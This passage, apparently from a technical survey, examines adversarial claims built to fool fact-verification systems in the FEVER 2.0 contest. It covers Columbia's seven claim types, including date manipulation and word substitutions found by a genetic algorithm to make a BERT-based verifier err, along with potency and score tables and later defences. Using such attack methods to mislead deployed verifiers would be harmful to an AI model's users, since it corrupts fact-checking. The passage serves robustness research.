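The best-supported explanation is that Papelo tends to answer "not enough information" when a claim looks unfamiliar. Malon built this default into the system. If any of the sentences it reads (128 per claim on average) supports the claim, the verdict is "supported". If none supports it but at least one refutes it, the verdict is "refuted". Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough information". About 93% of its training sentences were neutral, and Malon left out claims that needed several sentences of evidence.

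Thorne and colleagues observed this behaviour on their hand-written rules, and a version of those rules was one of the four attacks in the contest. For the other three, the evidence is indirect. On 18 of the Amherst team's claims with the verdict "not enough information", the systems averaged 76.39%, but their scores varied more than on any other type of claim. Differences in how readily systems give that verdict could therefore have changed the ranking. In Kim and Allan's trial of five claims, all either supported or refuted, Papelo got every verdict wrong, but so did Columbia's system, and five claims is a very small sample. The default cannot explain the whole result, because it can earn at most about 33 points and Papelo had 37.

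The opposite tendency may have lowered DOMLIN's resilience. Stammbach and Neumann passed only high-scoring sentences to its verifier. On the development claims for which the system found such sentences, the verifier recognised 93% of the supported claims but only 52% of those whose correct verdict was "not enough information". They named this verdict as the system's main weakness. Its effect on resilience is a guess, because the organisers did not publish each system's results by verdict.

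Papelo's method of judging sentences one at a time might also have helped, since the runner-up, UCLMR, does the same. But Athene also begins by comparing the claim with each sentence separately, and it came sixth. Malon built Papelo from a network that OpenAI had pre-trained on books, although Hidey and colleagues, the Columbia team, remark on Papelo's good result and describe its network as one without pre-training. Pre-training may have helped with unusual wording, but DOMLIN and Columbia's system also used pre-trained networks, so it does not explain why Papelo finished ahead of them.

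## A test set of compound, temporal and reworded claims

Columbia University's entry in the 2019 contest was the largest from an outside team. Hidey and colleagues created 1,000 claims for it, and the organisers kept half of them for the blind test. The team concentrated on compound claims, claims involving time, and variation in names and wording.

Hidey and colleagues based their choice partly on the errors of existing systems. They looked at claims on which three systems from the 2018 contest (UNC, UCLMR and Athene) disagreed. An automatic tagger found that the most common items in these claims were dates and figures such as percentages, sums of money and quantities. They did not report how common such items are in claims on which the systems agree, so this is only weak evidence that numbers cause the errors. The finished set covers dates but has no type for percentages, money or quantities.

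### Seven types of claim

Six of the seven types start from claims in the FEVER development set, whose verdicts and evidence were already known. The multi-hop temporal claims start from Wikipedia pages.

| Type | How the team made the claims | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | By program | Blue Jasmine features Sally Hawkins and Blue Jasmine was filmed in San Francisco | Not enough information |
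| Multi-hop | By hand | Goosebumps was directed by Rob Letterman, the person who co-wrote Shark Tale | Supported |
| Added unverifiable proposition | By hand | Roswell is an American TV series with 61 episodes | Not enough information |
| Date manipulation | By rule | Artpop was Gaga's second consecutive number-one record in the United States before 2010 | Refuted |
| Multi-hop temporal | By hand | The Indiana Territory's first governor lived long enough to see it become a state | Supported |
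| Entity disambiguation | By hand | Kate Hudson is a left wing political activist | Supported |
| Lexical substitution | By algorithm, then filtered by hand | The Last Song began shooting on Monday June 14th 2009 | Refuted |

### Compound claims

To make a conjunction, a program joins two claims about the same subject with a word such as "and", usually dropping the subject from one of them. It then works out the new verdict from the two old ones. Hidey and colleagues describe this rule in their paper, but Hidey (2020), in *Content Selection for Effective Counter-Argument Generation*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, describes it differently for one combination:

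| Verdicts of the two original claims | Verdict in the paper | Verdict in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, supported | Supported | Supported |
| Supported, refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Supported, not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| Refuted, refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Refuted, not enough information | **Refuted** | **Not enough information** |
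| Both not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information |

The paper's rule is logically correct, because one false part makes a conjunction false. However, based on the published counts, the program appears to have used the thesis's rule. The set contains 129 conjunctions, none of them supported, and 75 of them (58%) are labelled "not enough information". If the program had drawn pairs at random from equal numbers of each verdict and discarded the supported results, this share would be about 63% under the thesis's rule and 38% under the paper's. Hidey also writes that the method favours "not enough information", which fits only the thesis's rule.

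The draw was not fully random, since both claims had to share a subject, so this is only suggestive. If it is right, about a quarter of the conjunctions have the wrong verdict, and a system that correctly refutes one of those is marked wrong.

The multi-hop claims add a fact from a second page. The team looked for claims whose evidence comes from a single page and mentions another person or thing with its own page. For example, the evidence that Rob Letterman directed *Goosebumps* mentions Letterman, whose page credits him as a writer of *Shark Tale*. The team added that fact to the claim, so a system needs a sentence from each page to check it.

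The team created the unverifiable additions by adding details that the Wikipedia text does not mention to supported claims. For example, "Duff McKagan is an American citizen" became a claim that he is an American citizen born in Seattle. McKagan, a rock musician, was born there, but the correct verdict is "not enough information" because it is based only on the frozen copy of Wikipedia. A system that relied on knowledge from elsewhere would answer "supported" and be marked wrong.

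### Dates changed by rule

The date program searches for claims containing "in" followed by a date and makes seven new versions of each. Three versions use arithmetic, three use a range and one puts the date into words. Some of the published replacements for "in 2001" are:

| Kind of rule | New phrase | What a system has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 years before 2005 | 2005 − 4 = 2001 |
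| Range with one limit | before 2008 | Whether the event's year is earlier than 2008 |
| Range with two limits | between 1999 and 2003 | Whether the year falls between the two |
| Words | in the first decade of the 21st century | Which years the phrase covers |

One original claim is that the company Wildfang was founded in Portland, Oregon, in 2001. When the rule changes the date to "4 years before 2005", a system has to find the founding year in the evidence, do the subtraction and compare the two years. Both phrasings mean 2001, so the original verdict remains correct.

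Replacing a date with a range is riskier because it can make a false claim true. If a claim wrongly dates a 2003 event to 2001, for example, changing "in 2001" to "before 2008" makes it true. The Artpop example avoids this problem. Lady Gaga only started planning the album in 2011, so it cannot have topped a chart before 2010. But Hidey and colleagues describe no step for recalculating the verdict, and they do not list these claims among those they checked by hand. Some of the 129 refuted date claims may therefore be true.

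The 258 date claims are also less varied than they may appear. If the team kept all seven versions of each original, the claims come from only about 37 originals, and a system that cannot find the right page for one original may fail seven times. Not all the versions resemble the speeches and debates the team had in mind. People say "before 2008" or "in the 2000s", but rarely "4 years before 2005".

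### Two dates from two pages

For the multi-hop temporal claims, the team searched Wikipedia for sentences stating that someone is or was "the A of Y", where Y has its own page. They then compared the dates on the two pages and wrote a claim about how the events relate. To check the claim about the Indiana Territory, a system needs three sentences:

1. William Henry Harrison's page identifies him as the territory's first governor. The claim does not name him.
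2. The territory's page states that it existed from 4 July 1800 to 11 December 1816, when the remaining part of it became the state of Indiana.
3. Harrison's page gives his death as April 1841, a month after he took office as president.

Harrison died about 24 years after statehood, so the claim is supported. A system earns the FEVER point only if all three evidence sentences are among the five it returns. Searching with the claim's own words leads to the territory's page, but two of the three sentences are on Harrison's page.

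Hidey and colleagues give two other examples of this type that a person could judge correctly without looking up a date, because both are true almost by definition. One is that Senator Lisa Murkowski's father resigned from the Senate after serving as a senator. The other is that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup, an ice hockey tournament, was born before the tournament was first held. The difficulty with both claims is finding the evidence.

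### Shared names and substituted words

To write claims with ambiguous names, the team looked for subjects whose names lead to a Wikipedia disambiguation page, which lists pages with similar titles. They then chose another entry from the list and wrote a claim about it. For example, they started with a claim about the actor Patrick Stewart, found Patrick Maxwell Stewart on the list, and wrote "Patrick Stewart was a London merchant."

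All 46 claims of this type are supported, because each is true of one person with the name. But many readers would take "Kate Hudson" to mean the actress, and might reasonably judge the claim about the activist differently. Hidey acknowledges that it is unclear whom such a claim refers to. A system could assume the claim is about the most prominent person, but Hidey thinks it would probably need more context than one sentence, such as the post or article containing the claim.

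The lexical substitutions target the verifier more directly. The team trained a model on claims and their gold evidence, then used a genetic algorithm to find word replacements that made the model err. The algorithm produces many altered versions of a claim, keeps those that mislead the model most, then combines and alters them again. Replacements could be synonyms or more general or specific terms, such as "established" for "created" or "chief" for "leader". The team then removed claims that were ungrammatical or whose verdict no longer held, which the organisers had not done in their WordNet attack.

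### Potency by type and verdict

Hidey and colleagues submitted the claims to the contest's server. For each claim type and verdict, they calculated raw potency, the share of FEVER points that the systems lost. The number of claims is in brackets.

| Type | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | – | 55% (54) | 63% (75) |
| Multi-hop | 88% (100) | 93% (88) | 50% (99) |
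| Added unverifiable proposition | – | – | 50% (50) |
| Date manipulation | 59% (49) | 80% (129) | 46% (80) |
| Multi-hop temporal | 98% (46) | 98% (5) | 29% (4) |
| Entity disambiguation | 50% (46) | – | – |
| Lexical substitution | 70% (92) | 70% (57) | 38% (25) |

A program that always answered "not enough information" would score zero in the first two columns and full marks in the third. The real systems did barely better on supported and refuted multi-hop temporal claims.

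Except among conjunctions, "not enough information" claims were the easiest in each type that has all three verdicts, since they require no evidence. Among conjunctions, they had a higher potency than refuted claims. One likely reason is that a verifier finds evidence for one half of the claim and accepts the whole. Wrong verdicts from the labelling rule could also raise the potency, because they would all fall among the conjunctions labelled "not enough information".

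The counts add up to 999, with 333 for each verdict, as the contest's rule on balance required. They only partly match the team's summary, which lists 417 claims with multiple propositions, 313 temporal claims and 270 with lexical variation. The temporal totals agree, but the other two match to within one claim only if the 50 unverifiable additions count as lexical variation. Hidey and colleagues describe those additions as claims with multiple propositions.

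Some categories contain too few claims to support a conclusion. There are only five refuted multi-hop temporal claims and four with not enough information, so a single claim changes the result by 20 percentage points in the first group and 25 in the second. The 98% result for supported claims of this type is more reliable because it is based on 46 claims.

Hidey also uses the table to argue that the best of these claims are harder than those of TMLab, which won the contest, and says that supported and refuted multi-hop claims beat TMLab's by at least 21 points. That gap comes from comparing 88% with TMLab's potency of 66.83%, which the organisers had already reduced to account for faulty claims. TMLab's raw potency was 79.97% according to Hidey and colleagues (the organisers' figures imply 78.80%), so the smallest gap is only eight or nine points. TMLab's figure also includes claims with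 the verdict "not enough information". With those included for Columbia too, its multi-hop claims have a raw potency of 76%, slightly below TMLab's.

### The organisers' scores on correct claims

Thorne and colleagues published a separate breakdown of FEVER scores and label accuracy, averaged over eight systems. It covers only the blind-test claims their annotators accepted as correct. The last column below gives FEVER scores calculated from the potencies in the previous table, with each verdict weighted by its number of claims.

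| Type | Accepted claims | Label accuracy | FEVER score | FEVER score implied by the potency table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 130 | 51.64% | 31.54% | 24% |
| Multi-hop temporal | 24 | 24.48% | 8.33% | 7% |
| Date manipulation | 94 | 34.18% | 27.53% | 35% |
| Lexical substitution | 71 | 29.08% | 28.87% | 35% |
| Conjunction | 50 | 42.50% | 38.25% | 40% |
| Added unverifiable proposition | 20 | 55.63% | 55.63% | 50% |

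Most of the difference between the two sets of results comes from combining the verdicts. A potency of 88% or 93% for multi-hop claims implies a score of 12% or 7%, far below 31.54%. But the systems earned half the points on multi-hop claims with the verdict "not enough information". These make up a third of multi-hop claims and raise the overall score for them to 24%.

The remaining gap of about eight points must come from the choice of claims or systems. The potency table covers both halves of the set, including faulty claims, whereas the organisers counted only the correct claims in one half. Removing wrongly labelled claims can raise the score, or lower it if systems earned points by matching the wrong verdicts. Scores for dates and lexical substitutions were six to seven points lower in the organisers' analysis. Thorne and colleagues did not publish the mix of verdicts among the accepted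 claims, so readers cannot separate the effect of removing faulty claims from that of a change in the mix.

The organisers' breakdown has no row for ambiguous names, so it doesn't show whether their potency of 50% holds for correct claims alone. The rows above add up to 389 claims, but a correct rate of 81.44% on 501 claims means the annotators accepted 408. The missing 19 may be the claims with ambiguous names.

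### Correct verdicts and missing evidence

Label accuracy exceeds the FEVER score by 20 points for multi-hop claims and 16 for multi-hop temporal ones, so the systems often gave the correct verdict without complete evidence. In the *Goosebumps* example, a system could find the sentence naming the director, ignore *Shark Tale* and still answer "supported".

For lexical substitutions, the difference is only 0.2 points, so the systems almost never reached the correct verdict without the evidence. Their label accuracy of 29.08% is slightly below the rate expected from random guessing among three verdicts. The genetic algorithm selected these claims because a different model got them wrong, so the errors carried over to systems it did not target. The scores do not show how many of these errors began in the page search, which a changed word can also disrupt.

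On multi-hop temporal claims, a FEVER score of 8.33% means that each system earned two points out of 24. Some or all of these points may come from the few claims with the verdict "not enough information", which require neither evidence nor a comparison of dates. Liu and colleagues cite the results on multi-hop temporal claims as one sign that many models rely on shallow heuristics instead of deeper reasoning. The scores are compatible with that view, but a system that compared dates perfectly would score just as low if it never found both pages.

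### Faulty claims

The organisers' annotators rejected almost one in five of the blind-test claims. The organisers did not publish a rate for each type, but other figures imply one. Hidey and colleagues reported detailed results for the other half of the claims, which the organisers released for the repair phase, and the percentages reveal how many claims of most types that half contained. Subtracting these from the totals gives the approximate number in the blind test:

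| Type | Claims in blind test (implied) | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop temporal | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| Date manipulation | 116 | 94 | 81% |
| Added unverifiable proposition | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Lexical substitution | 90 | 71 | 79% |
| Conjunction | 70 | 50 | 71% |

Multi-hop temporal claims were the hardest but also the most reliable, so faulty claims cannot explain why they were so hard. Conjunctions were the least reliable, with annotators rejecting about 29% of them. That is close to the quarter that would be mislabelled if the program followed the thesis's rule, although clumsy sentences could also account for some rejections.

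Even the correct claims mostly keep FEVER's subject matter, such as who directed a film or when a band formed. Hidey notes that claims made in public are more often about events involving several people or things, and that some assert causes. Wikipedia may also report a disputed belief without endorsing it. For example, one sentence says it is a common theory that violent video games make young people more aggressive. It would be a mistake for a system to treat this sentence as evidence that the games have that effect, and none of the seven types tests for that mistake.

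## A system rebuilt to withstand the Columbia claims

The Columbia team that wrote these claims also built the contest's only repaired system. Their earlier entry learned to select evidence by trial and error. It picked sentences, gave one verdict on all of them together, and received the FEVER score as a reward. Hidey and colleagues changed how the system ranks pages and selects sentences and when it gives a verdict, and added rules for dates. Both versions use BERT, a language model whose original training text included Wikipedia. The team trained the new system only on ordinary FEVER claims.

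### Ranking pages by their titles

The system first gathers candidate pages. A keyword search finds 30, and an older Columbia method adds more using a Google search and the names and noun phrases in the claim. A ranking step then cuts the candidates to five.

The ranking uses only page titles, because a whole article is too long for BERT. For each candidate, BERT reads the title together with the claim and produces a list of numbers that describes the pair. Hidey and colleagues first trained it to tell the titles of gold evidence pages from those of other candidates. It was right 90% of the time, but about 84% of the validation pairs had wrong titles, so rejecting every title would have been right about 84% of the time.

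A title can be informative even if it does not appear in the claim. The claim "Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya" obviously matches the title "Michelle Obama". The title "Barack Obama" is a less obvious match, but the names Barack and Michelle often occur together in BERT's training text.

A pointer network, a neural network that picks items from a list one at a time, selects the final pages. At each step it gives every candidate a probability that depends on the items already picked. After choosing Michelle Obama's page, it can favour a page that completes the evidence, whereas a system that scores every page separately cannot take the earlier choice into account.

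### A verdict after every sentence

A second pointer network picks five sentences from the chosen pages, one at a time, and after each one gives a verdict based on all the sentences so far. In the Obama example, the first sentence states that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. Nothing yet connects him to Michelle Obama, so the correct verdict is "not enough information". Once the network adds a sentence that identifies him as her husband, the correct verdict becomes "refuted" and stays that way for the remaining three steps, because further evidence in FEVER does not contradict the gold evidence.

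The network learns from both tasks at once. For k steps, the quantities it tries to minimise are:

Evidence loss = −(1/k) × sum over steps of log P(correct sentence at that step)

Verdict loss = −(1/k) × sum over steps of log P(correct verdict at that step)

Joint loss = λ × evidence loss + verdict loss

Here P is the probability that the network gives to the correct choice. A probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the sum and one of 10% adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. The constant λ is the weight of the evidence loss, which Hidey and colleagues set to 1. Both predictions use the same internal state, so an error in either one changes how the network handles the other.

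This design also eases FEVER's shortage of training evidence for "not enough information", because a supported or refuted claim can now provide examples of that verdict at the steps before its evidence is complete. With five steps, the network also learns from five verdicts per claim instead of one.

To reach a final verdict, the system averages the probabilities over the steps. The last step is the likeliest to have all the evidence, but it also has the most irrelevant text. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation:

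| Step | New sentence | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Barack Obama was born in Hawaii | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| 2 | He is Michelle Obama's husband | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| 3 to 5 | Other sentences | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Average | | 5% | 69% | 26% |

The order of the sentences can change the verdict. If the sentence about the marriage came last, the first four steps would all favour "not enough information". The averages would then be 36% for "refuted" and 59% for "not enough information", and the system would give the wrong verdict even though it had all the evidence. Hidey and colleagues ran experiments to choose which steps to average, which may reduce this risk but does not remove it. Claims that need evidence from several pages are most at risk.

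### Rules for dates

Neural networks of the time were unreliable with numbers, so the team gave some claims about dates to a separate program that could replace the network's verdict. One such claim is that the Latvian Soviet Socialist Republic belonged to the Soviet Union "3 years after 2009".

A language tool splits the claim into its verb and the phrases around it. The phrase before the verb has no date, so the program discards it and keeps the one that ends in "3 years after 2009". It treats the selected evidence sentences the same way. If several contain dates, it uses the sentence the pointer network ranked highest. Here the evidence date is 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved.

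The program applies one of three rules, depending on the claim's wording. For a range such as "between 1999 and 2003", it checks whether the evidence date falls inside the range. For "before 2008", it compares the evidence date with 2008. For "3 years after 2009", it adds 3 to 2009 and compares the result, 2012, with the evidence date, 1991. The two years differ, so the program returns the verdict "refuted".

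The verdict is right, but the program has no information about what happened in either year. Latvia was a Soviet republic for a long period that ended in 1991, so a claim that it was one "3 years before 1980" would be true. But if the rule requires the dates to match, the program would compare 1977 with 1991 and refute the claim.

The rules closely follow the arithmetic and range phrases that the team's own program had put into its adversarial claims. Hidey and colleagues describe no rule for converting dates written in words, such as "the first decade of the 21st century". The rules also cannot help with the claim that the Indiana Territory's first governor lived to see it become a state, because that claim contains no date.

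### What each part contributed

The team tested the system on the 1,174 claims that the organisers had released for the repair phase, which came from all the attacks in the contest. They then removed parts of it to measure their effect:

| Version | Label accuracy | Evidence recall | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.13% | 63.28% | 43.36% |
| Without date rules | 45.14% | 63.28% | 41.91% |
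| Without date rules or page ranking | 44.29% | 58.32% | 39.86% |
| Earlier system | 44.04% | 57.56% | 36.20% |

The date rules corrected a net 35 verdicts but gained only 17 FEVER points. In the other cases, the system had the right verdict without a complete set of gold evidence. The date may have come from a sentence the annotators had not marked, or the rule may have been right by luck.

Page ranking mainly improved retrieval, raising evidence recall by five percentage points. The FEVER score rose by two points and label accuracy by less than one. For many claims, the verdict was evidently already right without the added evidence or stayed wrong with it.

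The largest gain, 3.66 points, is between the last two rows, although their label accuracy and evidence recall are almost equal. The main difference between these versions is the joint selection of sentences and verdicts. The right verdict and the right evidence may have coincided more often, or more of the correct verdicts may have been "not enough information", which earns a point without evidence. The results for Columbia's own claims make the second explanation plausible.

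### Results by type of claim

The next table compares the earlier system with the repaired one on Columbia's half of the released claims. The number of claims was inferred from the published percentages.

| Type | Claims | Label accuracy | Evidence recall | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 59 | 16.95% → 40.68% | 92.00% → 92.00% | 16.95% → 40.68% |
| Added unverifiable proposition | 25 | 48.00% → 80.00% | – | 48.00% → 80.00% |
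| Date manipulation | 142 | 30.99% → 53.52% | 79.59% → 79.59% | 27.46% → 42.25% |
| Entity disambiguation | 24 | 70.83% → 79.17% | 62.50% → 79.17% | 58.33% → 70.83% |
| Lexical substitution | 84 | 33.33% → 29.76% | 65.71% → 75.71% | 25.00% → 26.19% |
| Multi-hop | 86 | 55.81% → 33.72% | 29.07% → 45.35% | 19.77% → 17.44% |
| Multi-hop temporal | 30 | 3.33% → 3.33% | 10.34% → 13.79% | 0% → 0% |

On conjunctions, evidence recall did not change, so the whole gain came from better verdicts. Hidey and colleagues attribute this gain to having the system give a verdict after every sentence. They give examples in which the earlier system found the right evidence but overlooked an unverifiable detail, such as "stage" in "Taran Killam is a stage actor".

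However, about 58% of the conjunctions and all the unverifiable additions are labelled "not enough information", so a program that always gave this verdict would outscore the repaired system on both. If the team's program mislabelled some false conjunctions, as the published counts suggest, the repaired system also earned points for failing to refute them.

The multi-hop results support the same conclusion. Page ranking raised the number of claims with complete evidence from 25 to 39, but the earlier system gave the right verdict on 17 of its 25, and the new one on only 15 of its 39. Accuracy also fell on claims with incomplete evidence. Label accuracy and evidence recall both correspond to whole numbers out of 86, which suggests that every claim in this group is either supported or refuted. A system that had become too ready to answer "not enough information" would lose accuracy on these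 claims and gain it on the conjunctions and additions. Averaging over the steps could produce that tendency, since the early steps of a multi-hop claim favour "not enough information". Hidey and colleagues suspect that the model learned a bias in the claims or labels, but they did not publish its verdicts, so the cause is uncertain.

The gain on date manipulation is easier to explain. Evidence recall stayed the same, so the gain probably came from the date rules, which were built for these phrases. The FEVER score rose by 21 claims, close to the 17 that the rules added across the whole set.

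The rules did not help with multi-hop temporal claims. The repaired system found complete evidence for four of them and gave the wrong verdict on all four. For the claim that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the tournament was first held, it retrieved the pages on Bobby Orr and the tournament but had no way to compare his birth year, 1948, with 1976. Better retrieval would therefore not be enough, though retrieval is still the larger obstacle for this type, since the system did not find complete evidence for 25 of the 29 claims that need it.

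The page ranking helped with ambiguous names, although the system found complete evidence for only four more claims. The ranking also helped with a multi-hop claim that *Honeymoon* is a record by Elizabeth Woolridge Grant, the singer Lana Del Rey's legal name. The earlier system chose the page about honeymoons, while the new one found the pages on the singer and her album.

For changed wording, the team relied on BERT's ability to represent words in context. The earlier system also used BERT, so we can't tell from comparing the two whether that helps. The new system found complete evidence for 53 of the 70 lexical substitutions that require it, seven more than before, but scored only one more point. The problem lies in its verifier, which still failed on most of the claims for which it had the evidence.

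### Repairs made for known attacks

The team knew what kinds of claims the system would face. They had written them, including the 501 in the blind test, and the date rules match their templates. A different attack might exploit weaknesses they had not repaired. Hidey and colleagues concede that a system made of separate steps may need a new repair each time attackers change their methods. They suggest training the whole system as one, or rewriting unfamiliar claims to resemble those in FEVER before checking them.

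After the repairs, the system's score on the original FEVER test rose from 67.08% to 68.80%, so performance on ordinary claims did not fall. In the contest's blind test, its resilience rose from 32.92% to 36.61%, which moved Columbia from fourth place to second, just behind Papelo.

The released claims allow a more direct comparison. On these, the repaired system earned 45 more points than the earlier one on the 450 Columbia claims in the table above (a gain of ten percentage points) and 39 more on the other 724 (about five percentage points). About 50 of the 724 are probably Columbia's multi-hop claims with the verdict "not enough information", so some of the second gain may come from them. Even so, the repairs seem to have helped with other teams' attacks, though less than with Columbia's.

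A verifier can also improve on these claims without being designed for them. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, trained verifiers on pairs of nearly identical Wikipedia sentences, only one of which supports a given claim. They tested the verifiers on supported and refuted claims from the 2019 contest, with the gold evidence supplied. The larger of their two models got 72.58% right after training on FEVER and 82.51% after training on the new pairs. Adding a large general collection of sentence pairs to the FEVER training data lowered accuracy to 69.97%, so more data alone does not explain the gain.

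Like the attacks, many of the new claims require comparing numbers, because the writers avoided copying exact figures. Checking "more than 5 million" takes the same kind of comparison as checking "before 2008". The test supplies the evidence, so it doesn't cover the page search, where multi-hop claims cause the most trouble.

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2022) took the opposite approach and fine-tuned its verifier on 2,100 claims from the contest, along with some from another specialised set. It labelled 82.79% of 766 separate contest claims correctly, about two claims more than Schuster and colleagues' verifier did on the same set. Training on the attacks therefore brought no clear advantage, although the two verifiers differ in other ways that could also have affected the result.

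Such training can also do harm. When Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned two other verifiers on the specialised set, the verifiers' accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell by more than nine points. The set has no claims with the verdict "not enough information", and the verifiers became worse at recognising them. The *ProoFVer* verifier lost less than three points.

### A retriever that decides when to stop

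Later work on the Columbia claims returned to the page search. *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification* (Aly and Vlachos, 2022) introduced AdMIRaL, a retriever that searches in rounds and uses what it has found to guide the next search.

The paper's example is the claim that an Iraqi comedian born in 1973 hosted the 66th Primetime Emmy Awards. A search for these words finds the page on the ceremony, but it may also return pages about Iraqi comedians. The ceremony's page names Seth Meyers as the host. AdMIRaL gives the claim and the best sentences found so far to a language model, which generates the title of the next page one token at a time. The model can produce only titles that exist in the collection. Here it should produce "Seth Meyers", whose page describes him as American. The model also scores the new page together with the earlier sentences,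 so a page from the second round can rank above a poor match from the first.

Between rounds, another model checks whether the evidence is sufficient. It divides the claim into short phrases, matches each with a phrase in the evidence, and labels the two as equivalent, negations of each other, incompatible alternatives, or unrelated. After the first round, the evidence contains nothing about an Iraqi comedian, so the model labels that phrase "unrelated" and the search continues until no phrase has that label.

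Aly and Vlachos trained AdMIRaL on FEVER and tested it on the Columbia claims without further training. In the table, recall measures how often the top five pages include the needed pages. Exact match measures how often the retriever returns the needed pages and no others.

| Retriever | Recall, claims needing two pages | Recall, all claims | Exact match, claims needing two pages | Exact match, all claims |
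|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard keyword search | 22% | 55% | 13% | 36% |
| AdMIRaL's first round only | 54% | 77% | 48% | 69% |
| Later pages added at a fixed position | 72% | 84% | 50% | 71% |
| AdMIRaL | 74% | 86% | 56% | 73% |

Most of the gain in recall comes simply from searching again, since the version that puts later pages at a fixed position in the ranking is only two points behind AdMIRaL. Joint scoring matters more for exact match, where AdMIRaL leads by six points on claims that need two pages.

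The first round alone found both pages more often for the Columbia claims (54%) than for ordinary FEVER claims (36%). This may be because many of Columbia's multi-hop claims name the subject of the second page, as the *Goosebumps* claim names Rob Letterman.

These figures are for pages, so they cannot be compared with the Columbia system's recall of 45.35%, which requires complete sets of sentences. Aly and Vlachos did not report verdicts for the Columbia claims or break down the results by claim type, so it is unclear how AdMIRaL handles the multi-hop temporal ones. They note that their method of matching phrases is unsuited to time ranges and numbers. The method could help find Harrison's page, but it cannot determine that he outlived the Indiana Territory.

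### Language models on the 2019 claims

In *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval*, Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025) tested a newer kind of system on claims from the FEVER 2.0 contest. The system first searches DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, for the people and things a claim mentions, and a language model judges the claim against the five most relevant facts. If these are not enough, the model writes several web searches and the system judges the claim again using the results. Kolli and colleagues used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, without training them for the task.

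On supported and refuted claims, the system was right 93.1% of the time for ordinary FEVER and 73.2% for FEVER 2.0. Six years after the contest, its accuracy was still about 20 points lower on the adversarial claims. A system from 2024 had scored 73.3% on FEVER 2.0. With only two possible verdicts, random guessing would score about 50%.

Part of the loss probably comes from the system's design, because the database search retrieves only facts directly connected to a name in the claim. It can find where Barack Obama was born if the claim names him, but a claim about "Michelle Obama's husband" requires one lookup for the marriage and another for the birthplace. Kolli and colleagues leave such cases to the web search and acknowledge that the system does not reason over several steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger models that can plan a series of searches. Kolli and colleagues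 also did not separate the claims by type, so the result does not show whether multi-hop temporal claims remain as hard as they were in 2019.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 38 attacks on claims and found defences for only 10. Seven of those 10 attacks are Columbia's own claim types. The survey lists the Columbia system as a defence against all seven, and AdMIRaL as a second defence against multi-hop claims. The other three are the organisers' methods from 2019, for which the survey lists CLEVER, although Liu and colleagues note that it does not tackle those attacks directly.

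The count is generous because it includes any attack for which someone has proposed a defence, whether or not the defence works. It includes multi-hop temporal claims, on which the Columbia system scored zero, and lexical substitutions, on which it gained one point. Liu and colleagues themselves describe multi-hop temporal claims as unsolved. They say the same of SubsetNum, the Amherst team's comparisons of area, for which they list no defence.

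## Verdicts that follow the claim's wording and ignore the evidence

The systems described so far often found the right sentences and still gave the wrong verdict. One possible reason is that a verifier can learn to predict the verdict from the claim alone. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER claims without any evidence. BERT gave the correct verdict for 61.7% of the development claims, while always choosing the same verdict would be correct for 33.3%. NSMN, which does read the evidence, was only eight percentage points better than BERT.

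BERT could have learned some of the facts from its training on Wikipedia. To see how much such knowledge contributes, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler network, InferSent, on the claims alone. It was right 57.3% of the time with word representations learned from other text, and 54.1% of the time with random ones, which contain no knowledge of the world. Most of its success therefore came from patterns in the claims themselves, although knowledge from Wikipedia may explain part of BERT's higher score.

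Models can guess the verdict from the claim alone even more often when there are only two possible verdicts. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind as BERT, labelled 79.09% of supported and refuted claims correctly without evidence and 92.24% with it. A high score on such claims therefore does little to show that a verifier uses the evidence.

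### Phrases that give away the verdict

To find the patterns, Schuster and colleagues looked for short phrases that are both common and closely tied to one verdict. They used a measure called local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(phrase, verdict) = P(phrase and verdict together) × log[P(verdict given the phrase) ÷ P(verdict)]

The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the verdict much likelier than usual. Multiplying by the first term keeps rare phrases from topping the list. These are some of the top-ranked word pairs for "refuted", with LMI in millionths:

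| Phrase | LMI in training claims | Refuted, training claims | Refuted, development claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 96% |
| to be | 438 | 50% | 65% |

"Yet to" is a stronger sign of a refuted claim than "did not", but "did not" has twice the local mutual information (LMI) because it is more common. Both phrases appear in refuted claims because annotators often made false claims by negating true ones. In slides on the study, Schuster and colleagues list "at least one" as a sign of a supported claim, as in "There has been at least one windstorm in Stanley Park."

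The development claims contain the same patterns, so a verifier that learns them gets a higher score on the ordinary FEVER evaluation. The patterns may also explain the many errors on the organisers' hand-written negations, some of which are supported claims containing "not".

### Four pairs with balanced verdicts

Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which the wording of a claim does not help. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER and wrote a new claim and new evidence that contradict the originals. Combining the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs:

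| Claim | Evidence | Correct verdict | Verdict from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | He played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Refuted | Refuted |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | The Giants were his only team | Supported | Refuted |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | He played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Supported | Supported |
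| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | The Giants were his only team | Refuted | Supported |

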